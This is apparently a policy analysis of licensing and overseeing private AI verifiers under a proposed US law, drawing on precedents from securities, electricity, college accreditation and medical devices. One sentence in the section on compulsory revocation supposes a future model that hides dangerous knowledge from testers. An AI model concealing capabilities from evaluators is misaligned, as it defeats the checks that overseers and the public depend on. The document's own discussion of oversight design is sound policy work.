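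A developer can influence a verifier through job offers and future access as well as money. Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes independence guidelines from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, for not addressing future access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* describes a hypothetical evaluator who receives a job offer during an evaluation and fears losing the job and future invitations if the report is bad. An evaluator who charges nothing can have the same fear. The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier a legal right of access, but only while it holds the contract.

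Charitable funding is also an incomplete solution. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and staff. A donor with AI investments is usually a weaker threat than a client, because the donor does not lose a product launch over one unfavorable report. But it can influence which evaluators survive and what they study.

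### Government assignment

The most direct remedy is for the parent agency to choose the verifier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. An industry fee would pay for the work, but participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could presumably stay out. Assignment would therefore work better alongside the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier.

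Congress considered a similar idea for credit rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex debt securities, so that the banks issuing them could no longer shop for a good rating. The final law replaced the plan with a study and left the next step to the SEC, which never introduced the system. Assignment takes something valuable from both sides of the market, so both have reason to oppose it.

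Assignment also weakens the competition that Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets rely on, because a verifier with guaranteed work has less reason to improve. The agency could restore some of that incentive by giving more assignments to verifiers that do well on the agency's tests, as Gujarat did by paying accurate auditors more.

A developer could fairly object to a verifier that has weak security or has recently worked for a competitor. The agency could let developers reject a verifier for a stated reason of this kind and then draw another at random. Letting them reject one without giving a reason would be harder to defend when there are only three to choose from, because each developer could avoid the strictest.

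Assigning verifiers would also give officials a new way to favor or punish a company. A random draw among qualified verifiers limits this risk if the agency publishes its method before each draw.

### Pooled fees

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies contribute to a shared fund that selects and pays the assessors, so that companies pay for assessments without choosing who does them. Each company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money.

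The weakness is that the companies would contribute voluntarily. If four developers each provided a quarter of the money, one could threaten to withdraw its share after an unfavorable report, and all four could refuse to pay for an unwelcome investigation, as the audit firms did in 2000. The size of the contribution would also need protection, because a developer that disliked strict testing could accept the fund's choice of verifier but lobby for a budget too small for thorough tests.

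A compulsory levy would solve the first problem. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would impose a small one by charging large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend those fees to pay for assessments.

The second problem would then move to the government, as it has at the PCAOB. As a safeguard, the law could set a formula, such as a share of each developer's spending on AI, and let the agency depart from it only with published reasons. The formula could come to raise too much or too little money as the technology changed, so the law should also require regular review. FERC's audit of NERC is a useful model for checking that the money goes to assessments.

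Neither a levy nor a voluntary pool does much to make a verifier independent if the developer still chooses it. The money would come from a different account, but the verifier would still lose the work if the developer left.

### Fixed terms and compulsory rotation

A less disruptive option lets the developer choose its verifier but not dismiss it. The contract might run for three years, with no renewal, and end early only if the agency agrees. The verifier could then issue an unfavorable report without losing the client any sooner. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors after a set period.

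Gujarat's experience is discouraging, because its old system limited an audit firm to three years in a row at one plant and the reports were still unreliable. A plant could presumably drop its auditor before the three years were up, and auditors who had to leave could still use a reputation for leniency to win work at other plants. A fixed term would prevent early dismissal, but a verifier could still be lenient to attract its next client.

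Rotation also works badly with few verifiers. A developer that may not hire the same verifier twice in a row could alternate between two lenient ones and never use a third. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to use every available verifier before returning to one. Weil notes that Connecticut's new pilot may approve up to five, so with three-year terms a full cycle could take 15 years. The order would matter a good deal in a cycle that long, and the agency might as well choose it at random.

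Each change of verifier also loses knowledge of the developer's systems. If a new verifier needs six months to understand them, it will spend a sixth of a three-year term learning, and a developer that releases a model every 90 days will release two in that time. Overlapping the outgoing and incoming verifiers' terms would help but would mean paying both.

Requiring companies to change audit firms is also politically difficult. When Congress wrote the 2002 audit law, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not adopt it. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011, then dropped it after the House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it. US law requires only that the partner in charge of an audit change every five years. EU law generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

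### Liability insurance

Weil's proposal, published by the Institute for Law & AI, would replace paid verifiers with insurers by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay the company that checks it, but that company would lose money when it was wrong.

Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage and the true chance of a claim that large is 1% a year. The insurer needs a premium of at least $10 million a year to break even. If it wins the client by assuming a chance of 0.1% and charging $1 million, it can expect to lose $9 million a year, whereas an ordinary verifier that made the same mistake would keep its whole fee.

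The institute's website, LawAI, also explains why an insurer would try to make its clients safer. Lower risk lets the insurer attract customers with lower premiums, and any safety improvement after it sells a policy reduces its losses. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving.

But insurers need to know enough to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Getting this information is easier with only a few frontier developers, because a law could give insurers the access that the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers. Insurers would still lack past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

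The coverage limit is a more serious objection, because an insurer that covers up to $1 billion pays the same whether an accident causes $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. Trout (2024) proposes that the government run a compulsory scheme for such risks and charge each developer according to how dangerous its work is. This would let the government reward safer developers directly, but officials would have to estimate the risk themselves. Trout also accepts that even a government could not pay for existential risks.

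A government could also make developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests they might then insure each other, as many large US law firms do, and watch each other's safety more closely. Competitors would understand the technology better than most insurers. But they would have to give one another access to sensitive systems, and each would have a financial reason to help keep another's accident quiet.

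## Penalties, suspension and loss of the license

Unlike an insurer, an ordinary private regulator that misjudges an AI developer faces only the penalties its parent agency imposes. Agencies can impose sanctions ranging from a public reprimand to loss of the license, but they have used mild sanctions far more often than harsh ones.

### From censure to revocation

A censure is a formal public reprimand, which embarrasses a private regulator's leaders but carries no direct financial penalty. An agency can also fine the private regulator or order it to change its board, staff or procedures by a deadline. A limit on activities stops one kind of work, suspension stops all work temporarily, and revocation ends the license. An agency can also issue a license that expires after a few years, so that the holder has to earn it again.

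Under Section 19(h) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC may, after a hearing, censure a self-regulatory organization (SRO), limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to 12 months or revoke it. The SEC must find that the SRO broke the law or its own rules, cannot comply with them, or failed without a reasonable excuse to enforce them. The SEC can also directly expel a brokerage from FINRA, the brokerage industry's SRO, if the brokerage willfully broke the securities laws, so a lenient FINRA cannot fully protect a member.

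Section 19(h) does not mention fines, but the SEC has used other parts of securities law to fine exchanges, which are also SROs. In 2013 the Chicago Board Options Exchange paid $6 million to settle charges that it had failed to police a member firm's short selling and had then helped the firm respond to the SEC's investigation.

Under the eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), FERC can, after a hearing, fine NERC or suspend or withdraw its certification. FERC's *Overview of ERO Final Rule* calls the loss of certification a "final resort" and says FERC expects to impose fines only in extraordinary circumstances.

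Neither the SEC nor the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has ever withdrawn the license of its main private regulator. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered with the SEC in 1939, and NERC has held its certification from FERC since 2006.

| Sanction | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Censure | Yes; used against the NASD in 1996 | Not listed, but FERC may take any "necessary and appropriate" action |
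| Ordered reforms | Used against the NASD in 1996, with its consent | Yes; used in 2020 |
| Fines | Not in section 19(h), though the SEC has fined exchanges under other provisions | Yes |
| Limits on activities | Yes | Not listed |
| Suspension | Up to 12 months | Yes, with no stated maximum |
| Revocation | Yes; never used against FINRA or the NASD | Yes; never used |
| Expiry | None | None, but FERC reviews NERC's performance every five years |

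FERC's five-year review of NERC is the closest either agency comes to a renewal, but NERC does not have to reapply. In one such review, FERC (2020) found that NERC still met the criteria for certification, but ordered it to supply more information within 90 days and revise parts of its rules of procedure within 180 days. If NERC had ignored the order, FERC could have started proceedings to decertify it. FERC later proposed holding the review every three years, then withdrew the plan.

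### The 1996 case against the NASD

In the 1990s the NASD regulated US brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, and they kept the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks the dealers quoted only even eighths, such as $10.25 and $10.50. The narrowest spread was therefore 25 cents instead of 12.5, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125.

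The NASD knew by 1990 that dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, but it did not assign its investigators to look into it. The practice became widely known only in 1994, when the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence of it. The Spokesman-Review reported one official's estimate that investors had overpaid by tens of millions of dollars in recent years.

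In its order against the NASD, the SEC (1996) attributed the NASD's failure partly to dealers' undue influence over it. The NASD had not properly enforced the rules requiring dealers to trade at the prices they quote and to report trades promptly. It had also held some firms applying for membership to requirements that were not in its rules, and had taken too long over their applications. Established dealers benefited from both the lax enforcement and the obstacles to new competitors.

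The SEC censured the NASD, which accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings. The NASD also had to carry out 14 reforms, most of them within a year. At least half its board had to come from outside the industry. Its staff gained sole control over which cases to investigate and prosecute, so committees of dealers no longer had a say in whether to bring charges. The NASD had two years to build a record of every order from the customer's first contact to the final trade. An independent consultant had to report on progress after six months and then once a year for three years.

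The SEC did not fine the NASD, taking into account its commitment to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and staff. Forgoing a fine made sense for a single regulator funded by compulsory fees, because a fine would have either left it with less money for the work it was neglecting or fallen on members that had done nothing wrong.

The order dealt with the cause of the leniency as well as the bad decisions. It is harder to tell how much the order saved investors, because in the same month the SEC adopted new trading rules that also pushed dealers to offer better prices. The SEC also acted slowly, six years after the NASD learned of the problem.

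### The accreditor that lost recognition twice

US students can get federal grants and loans only at colleges whose accreditor the Department of Education recognizes. In 2016 the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited about 240 colleges, many of them for-profit. It had kept accrediting campuses of Corinthian Colleges until that chain collapsed in 2015, after regulators accused Corinthian of misleading students about their job prospects.

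The department withdrew ACICS's recognition in December 2016. The colleges ACICS accredited had 18 months to find another accreditor, and their students could receive federal aid in the meantime. But some student visas also depended on recognized accreditation, and the visa rules had no grace period.

In March 2018 a federal judge sent the decision back because the department had not considered tens of thousands of pages of evidence from ACICS. Education Secretary Betsy DeVos restored ACICS's recognition temporarily in April, about two months before the colleges' time ran out, and fully in November. Many colleges had already moved to other accreditors. Those that had waited kept their access to federal aid without having to satisfy a new accreditor.

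Education Corporation of America, which ran Virginia College and several other chains, was short of money, and another accreditor had turned Virginia College down. On December 4, 2018, the company's accreditor, ACICS, suspended its accreditation. The company closed its campuses the next day, leaving about 20,000 students to find somewhere else to finish. Students unable to do so could apply to have their federal loans canceled.

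In 2020 *USA Today* reported that the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had accredited a university in South Dakota that appeared to have no students or teachers. The US Department of Education ended ACICS's recognition in 2021 and rejected its appeal in August 2022. By then ACICS accredited fewer than 30 colleges, so its loss of recognition disrupted far fewer students than in 2016.

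The 18 months gave most of the colleges that could satisfy another accreditor time to move, as intended. The department's procedural mistake did more damage, because it gave a weak accreditor four more years and rewarded the colleges that had counted on the decision being reversed.

### When every notified body had to reapply

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, announced its regular factory visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants.

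The EU first tightened its checks on notified bodies for medical devices, and their number fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. In 2017 it passed a new law that made all of them reapply. The authorities began taking applications that November and approved the first body 14 months later. When the law took full effect in May 2021, after a year's postponement, only about 20 had approval. That number rose to 36 by the end of 2022 and about 50 by 2025.

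Some weak bodies presumably failed or chose not to apply, as the EU had hoped. But slow processing also reduced the number of bodies, and the British ones dropped out because of Brexit. The new law also required more work on each device. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990.

Manufacturers warned that hospitals would run out of some devices. In 2023 the EU allowed many older devices to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, instead of May 2024. Patients therefore continued to depend on certificates issued under a system the EU had judged inadequate. Replacing that system may well have produced better notified bodies, but it reduced the capacity to certify devices before the replacements were ready.

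An AI agency could avoid this by letting licenses expire in different years. With three verifiers and three-year licenses, it would review one verifier a year while the other two kept working. Renewal also puts the burden of proof on the verifier, which must show that its methods still work. To revoke a license, the agency must show that the verifier has failed.

In the United States, an expiry date would not force the agency to decide on time. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, a license for continuing work stays in force until the agency rules on a timely application for renewal. An overstretched agency could therefore leave an outdated verifier in business by not answering. An AI law could set a deadline for the ruling, after which the verifier may keep its existing clients but not take new ones.

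### Why agencies hesitate

Revoking a license harms firms and people who relied on it and did nothing wrong. Students at colleges accredited by ACICS had not chosen its standards, and most medical device manufacturers had nothing to do with the breast implant maker PIP. An official who revokes a license will have to answer for this disruption almost immediately, while the harm from leaving a weak regulator in place may come years later or never.

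The other obstacle is the lack of a replacement. The SEC once closed an SRO, the San Francisco Mining Exchange, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1967. The exchange was a small market for mining shares, and investors had other places to trade. If the SEC closed FINRA, it would have to supervise the country's brokerages itself or find a new body to do so.

Closing a private regulator can be quite routine when neighboring regulators can take over its work. NERC delegates much of its enforcement to regional bodies. NERC's *FERC Approves Petition for FRCC RE Dissolution Actions* (2019) describes a plan to move Florida's utilities to the neighboring region's body on July 1, 2019, and to end the Florida body's role on August 31, which left two months for unfinished business. Utility Dive described an earlier case in which two bodies took over the utilities of a third. These closures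 were agreed rather than imposed as punishments, and the utilities stayed under the same national standards, whereas an AI developer that changed verifiers might face different tests.

### Compulsory revocation and the good verifier

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license on any of six grounds. Mandatory revocation is supposed to stop officials from excusing a verifier they find useful. But two of the grounds are so strict that the Under Secretary could hardly apply them as written.

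One ground for revoking a license under the bill is that a model the verifier assessed fails to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. Suppose a verifier does 16 assessments a year, one model in three has a serious problem, and the verifier misses one in ten of those problems. Each assessment then has a one in 30 chance of missing a serious problem, so the chance of at least one miss is 42% in a year and 80% in three years. If the government found every miss and treated each as such a failure, it would probably have to close this fairly good verifier within three years. Officials would be more likely to avoid making the finding, and the same reluctance would protect bad verifiers.

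The other ground for revocation is that advances in technology have made the verifier's methods obsolete. A new model ability, such as hiding dangerous knowledge from testers, could make every verifier's methods obsolete in the same month. On a literal reading, the Under Secretary would then have to revoke every license when the government most needed people who could test models.

The Administrative Procedure Act softens this somewhat by normally requiring an agency to tell a license holder in writing what is wrong, and give it a chance to comply, before starting proceedings to revoke the license. A verifier that filed a report a day late, or that could update its tests within a few weeks, would therefore usually keep its license. The agency can skip these steps in cases of willful misconduct, or when public health, interest or safety requires faster action. It could claim the second exception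 fairly often when the subject is catastrophic risk. A missed problem is also harder to correct than a late report, because the verifier cannot undo its earlier finding.

It would be better to require the Under Secretary to respond but allow a choice from a fixed range of responses. For a first serious miss, the verifier might have to replace its test and recheck its other clients' models at its own expense. If its biological tests were outdated, the agency could bar it from biological assessments until it fixed the tests, but let it keep testing for cyber risks. The agency could also stop a verifier from taking new clients, which would cost the verifier money without leaving any developer unchecked. The bill's requirement for rules on corrective action may allow the first of these responses, but the agency would have clearer authority if Congress listed all three.

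### Fines, immunity and a bond

Congress would also have to authorize fines for verifiers, because a US agency cannot create them by regulation without a statute. Fines suit competing verifiers better than they suit a single regulator like the NASD. A verifier that passed the whole cost of a fine on to its clients would lose some of them to competitors, so its owners bear more of the cost.

A fine works only if the verifier can pay it. A $20 million fine would bankrupt a testing organization with $5 million in the bank, so raising the fine to $200 million would add little deterrence. The law could require each verifier to deposit a bond, which it would forfeit for serious failures. A bond would also deter a verifier that planned to leave the business and no longer cared about its license. But a large bond would keep out small newcomers, and the market already has too few verifiers. The agency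 could reduce this problem by setting the bond in proportion to the verifier's fees.

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits, which makes fines more necessary. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, this immunity would continue after a verifier lost its license. A verifier that obtained a license with a misleading plan, approved a dangerous model, and lost the license a year later would still be immune from most claims over that model.

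In 2021 French appeals courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to many of the women with PIP implants, although the company said PIP had deceived it too. Unlimited liability on that scale could put an AI verifier out of business, and few organizations would take the work on those terms. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at a few years' fees, and remove the cap if the verifier obtained its license by deception or concealed what it found.

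### Should the clients lose their protection too?

Ball would end developers' protection from lawsuits if their private regulator lost its license, to stop them from flocking to the most lenient regulator. In his example, companies A and B both use a lenient regulator, and B's model causes major harm. The government then revokes the regulator's license, which exposes A to lawsuits as well as B.

The threat of revocation gives a developer a reason to avoid a lenient regulator. Suppose leniency would save the developer $5 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $500 million in claims. Choosing the lenient regulator would then cost more than it saves, on average, if the chance of revocation is more than 1% a year. Developers also know more than officials do about how thorough a regulator's tests are, and the threat gives them a reason to act on what they know.

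But A may not be able to see how the regulator treats B, a competitor whose files are confidential. A could lose its protection even if the regulator tested A's own models thoroughly. The threat of revocation also becomes less believable as the regulator grows. Officials might revoke the license of a regulator with one small client, but they would be much more reluctant to expose three of the country's five leading developers to lawsuits. A developer that understood this would choose the largest regulator, whether or not it was strict. The penalty could therefore encourage the crowding that Ball wants to prevent.

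Ball does not specify whether developers would lose protection for harm that had already happened. If they lost it only for future harm, the victims of B's model might still be unable to sue B, unless B had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Meanwhile, Company A, whose models had hurt nobody, would face new risks until it found another regulator.

Ball admits that the penalty is a "blunt instrument" and wants the government to use it only for serious misconduct. That leaves little to deter ordinary carelessness, because the government body he proposes has no express power to fine a private regulator. A fairer version would judge each developer separately, so that officials could revoke a regulator's license without punishing safe developers. Developers would keep their protection for 90 days while another regulator checked them. Those that failed would lose it, including for past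 harm caused by the weaknesses the check found. Developers would still have a reason to avoid lenient regulators, because those that had relied on one would be more likely to fail.

### When the largest of three verifiers closes

Suppose three verifiers serve five developers. Verifier A has three clients, and B and C have one each. Each developer releases a model every 90 days, and B and C could each handle two assessments in that time without hiring anyone. The agency finds that A has been skipping tests and revokes its license.

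In the next 90 days, the developers release five new models. The three models that A most recently approved also need a fresh assessment, for a total of eight. B and C can do four, so four have to wait. If B and C then hire enough of A's former staff to do six assessments every 90 days, and five new models still arrive in each period, they can clear only one from the backlog per period. They catch up about 15 months after the revocation.

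If A keeps working for the first 90 days under a manager the agency appoints, it can assess its three clients' new models. Only one assessment then has to wait, and B and C catch up within about six months. US securities law allows something similar for clearing agencies, which complete trades after buyers and sellers have agreed on them. If a clearing agency loses its registration, a court can appoint the SEC or its nominee as trustee to run the business or close it in an orderly way. An appointed manager would be most useful where the verifier's methods or leaders were at fault, but if A's assessors had falsified results, the agency would have to replace them before trusting any new assessments from A.

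The FRONTIER Act has no transition rules, although the Under Secretary could write some by regulation. Without them, A's three clients would probably be in breach as soon as A lost its license, because they must retain a licensed verifier. Courts could fine each client up to $1 million a day, or up to $270 million in total over 90 days. A might also argue that it no longer had to keep its files for five years, because the bill places that duty on verifiers and defines a verifier as an organization that has a license. The clients would still have to keep their own copies.

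The transition rules should cover at least the following:

- **Time to switch.** Clients that were not at fault get 90 days to hire a new verifier without being fined, and longer if no other verifier has room.
- **New models.** During that time, clients tell the agency before releasing a model and let its staff run a short set of tests for the most dangerous abilities.
- **Past approvals.** The closed verifier's favorable findings become provisional. The agency decides which models to reassess first, starting with the most capable ones and those for which the verifier skipped tests.
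- **Choice of replacement.** The agency assigns the clients to other verifiers, so that they cannot all pick the most lenient.
- **Records.** The closed verifier hands over its files, test questions and settings, and its duty to keep copies outlasts the license.
- **Staff.** Assessors who were not at fault can join another verifier immediately.
- **Cost.** The closed verifier's bond pays for the manager and the repeat assessments.
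- **Other laws.** Any state law, contract or insurance policy that depends on the assessment gets the same grace period, so that developers are not caught out as ACICS's foreign students were.

The agency could also prevent much of the problem by limiting each verifier to two of the five developers and requiring it to keep room for one more. Two of the three verifiers would then have two clients each, and the third would have one. If the agency closed any one of them, the other two could take on its clients without hiring anyone. Developers would have to pay for the spare capacity, which the verifiers could use in normal times to repeat one another's assessments.

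## Whether the parent agency can and will use its powers

To close a large verifier in an orderly way, an agency needs enough staff to reassign the verifier's clients, test new models and recheck old approvals. An agency without that staff will tend to leave bad verifiers alone. The opposite danger is an agency that uses its powers readily, but to punish critics or pursue aims unrelated to safety. A law has to guard against both dangers, but some protections against abuse also slow down an agency that is doing its job.

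### An office created in one sentence

In 2025 the SEC had about 4,200 employees and a budget of roughly $2.1 billion. FERC had about 1,500 employees and a budget of roughly $500 million. Only a small part of either workforce oversees FINRA or NERC, but those employees can call on lawyers, economists and inspectors elsewhere in their agency. Both agencies offset their costs with fees from the markets and companies they regulate.

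The FRONTIER Act's parent agency would have to be built from scratch. The U.S. House of Representatives bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, in one sentence of its definitions. It has no section setting up an office, authorizes no money for one, and gives no special power to hire experts. Its only fees cover the cost of registering developers. Unlike Commerce's other Under Secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation, so senators would have no hearing at which to question a nominee's qualifications.

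Critics contrast this with the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the bill came. That draft gave much of the same work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. It authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029 and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

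The new office would also have to work fast. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on developers' safety frameworks and on licensing verifiers, as well as criteria for which changes to a model or framework are significant. The office would also need confidential systems for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks. Each rule has to go through public comment. If appointing an Under Secretary and hiring staff took 60 days, drafting took 45 and the comment period lasted 45, the office would have 30 days left to read the comments, revise the rules and publish them.

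Missing the deadline would carry no penalty. The duty to hire a verifier begins only after the first license is issued, so a late license would postpone it, but the bill's limits on state law would not wait for that license. If the federal office is slow, there could be a period when states can't enforce their own audit requirements and no federally licensed verifier exists. The yearly compliance audits would still apply, but they are a weaker check.

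### Money, staff and the supporters' reply

CAISI is small too. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. A separate bill by Obernolte, which a House committee approved unanimously in June, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Two of the center's senior people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left around the time the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

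By a rough estimate, rechecking verifiers' work need not be expensive. Five developers that each release a model every 90 days would produce about 20 assessments a year. If the agency repeated half of them, and each took a team of six specialists two months, two teams could do the work. At $300,000 a person for pay, benefits and overhead, the teams would cost $3.6 million a year, plus computing. That is small compared with the SEC's budget, but more than a third of CAISI's.

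Recruiting the 12 specialists may be harder than funding their positions, because most federal salaries stop at around $200,000 and AI companies pay people with these skills several times as much. The lack of hiring power could therefore be a bigger obstacle than the lack of money.

Supporters of the bill reply that private verifiers are supposed to supply the expertise. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill would draw engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government AI institutes into the new verifiers, while Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, but he doesn't think it needs to be in charge of regulation. He says it could develop testing methods that everyone respects while other officials handle licensing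 and enforcement.

This is a good answer to the worry that government can't assess every model itself, but it is less convincing on oversight of the verifiers. King expects them to do rigorous work partly because Commerce can take away their licenses for shoddy work, but someone at Commerce has to be able to recognize shoddy work. CAISI's staff could do that if the law required the two offices to cooperate and gave CAISI enough people, but the bill does neither.

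California's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency, already exists, and its departments run the state's technology, purchasing, personnel and tax collection. But it has little experience of judging private auditors or frontier AI. It has almost 16 months from the signing of SB 813 to write its criteria, and working groups to help. Because the scheme is voluntary, the agency can begin with a few applicants, and a delay would not put any developer in breach of the law. Its work would grow quickly if insurers or courts came to rely on its designations.

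### The campaign to change college accreditation

College accreditation shows how a government can redirect private regulators it does not run. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation, which the American Council on Education's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* (2026) summarizes as calling for new accreditors, prohibiting policies that support diversity, and requiring attention to "intellectual diversity". The Department of Education later awarded nearly $15 million to support emerging accreditors and to help colleges gain accreditation or change accreditors.

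In August 2026, the Department of Education proposed new rules for recognizing accreditors. The summary of its *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* lists carrying out the order and "other Administration priorities" as one purpose. Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the final version, published on October 29, made no substantive changes to the draft. From July 2027, accreditors will have to set standards on intellectual diversity and change how they police civil rights law.

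Blake (2026), in *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*, reports that the department dealt with more than 7,000 comments on its accreditation rule in just over a month. Dozens of higher education groups had objected that the rule would intrude on colleges' independence and make it too easy for new accreditors to qualify. An AI office with 30 days left before its deadline would face similar pressure to treat comments as a formality.

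Nicholas Kent, the department's chief higher education official, says the rule depoliticizes accreditation. He calls the existing accreditors a "cartel" that protected its own interests, and says the rule will shift their attention from ideology to whether students succeed. Not all opinion outside the department is hostile. *The good, the bad, and the vague*, from the free-speech group FIRE, concludes that the rule strengthens protection for campus speech in some places and could cause problems in others.

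At least one accreditor has already responded to the Department of Education's new accreditation rule. On November 6 the Middle States Commission, which accredits Columbia University, announced a review of its standards (Cherukuri, 2026, *Columbia’s accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule*). The government didn't have to write those standards or replace anyone on the commission's board. The commission had a strong reason to comply because its colleges' federal student aid was at stake.

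The department has also been deciding individual cases, with advice from an 18-member committee. The education secretary, the House and the Senate each appoint six of the members.

- **Law schools.** Department staff recommended in August that the government stop recognizing the American Bar Association's accreditation council. The committee put off its vote after seven hours of discussion, as Blake (2026), in *Accreditor Panel Tables Vote on ABA Recognition*, described, and then deadlocked. By December 3 officials planned to go ahead anyway. Veterans can use their education benefits only at law schools with a recognized accreditor, so Blake (2026), in *Law School Accreditation Decision Poses Threat to Veterans, Experts Say*, reported that no law school would qualify.
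- **Psychology.** The committee recommended suspending the American Psychological Association's accreditor over alleged failures to address antisemitism, according to Moody (2026), in *ED Accreditation Committee Recommends Suspending APA*.
- **Cosmetology.** The committee recommended withdrawing recognition from the main accreditor of beauty schools. In October the department chose a milder penalty and barred it from adding members while it fixes its problems, as Moody (2026), in *ED Restricts Membership for Cosmetology Accreditor*, reported.

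Some of this may be ordinary oversight. The department was far too lenient with ACICS, the accreditor it recognized again in 2018, and a government that never withdraws recognition gives accreditors little reason to be careful. But the designers of an AI regime should worry about how easily the department added new goals to an existing license. An Under Secretary could try something similar by requiring verifiers to test whether models give politically acceptable answers. The FRONTIER Act makes that difficult because it ties assessments to catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. Its requirement that verifiers be independent of the AI industry is vaguer, and an official could use it to refuse a license to an organization the administration disliked.

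### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some agencies from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The law allowed the president to fire members of the FTC, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the only reason she received was that keeping her would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

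On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. According to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Justice Sotomayor dissented, writing that Congress had created these agencies to keep some work, such as nuclear safety, at a distance from party politics.

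The ruling affects the three main parent agencies in slightly different ways:

- **FTC.** The president can dismiss commissioners at will, and with them the officials who have the final say over HISA's rules.
- **FERC.** The law still lists the same three grounds for dismissal, and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School points out that the ruling did not explicitly strike it down. The law professor Joel Eisen thinks no legal doctrine would now stop a president from firing a commissioner.
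- **SEC.** The securities laws never expressly protected its commissioners. The Supreme Court merely assumed in the PCAOB case that they had protection, and that assumption probably no longer holds.

A president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners who refuse to replace the PCAOB's board, which has changed several times when control of the SEC changed. FINRA's governors and NERC's trustees are safer because the president can't remove them directly, but the president can choose who approves their rules. Jody Freeman of Harvard recalled that FERC resisted efforts to favor coal in Trump's first term and strongly doubted that it would resist again.

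For AI, the ruling weakens the case for replacing the Under Secretary with an independent commission, because the president could probably fire its members as easily as an Under Secretary. Secure terms are now hard to defend for any federal body that sets binding tests, though easier to defend for a panel that only gives advice. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known that presidents would "come to control them". Anyone drafting an AI law now can assume that presidents will control the agency, and decide what powers to give it on that basis.

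### Who should be able to stop a model

Some people cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as one reason to limit executive power over AI. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, although another federal court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Those who cite the case argue that a government willing to treat a company this way over a contract might also block its models for reasons unrelated to safety.

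In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court approval requirement in the company's draft bill. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse. He compared it to the emergency procedures for workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

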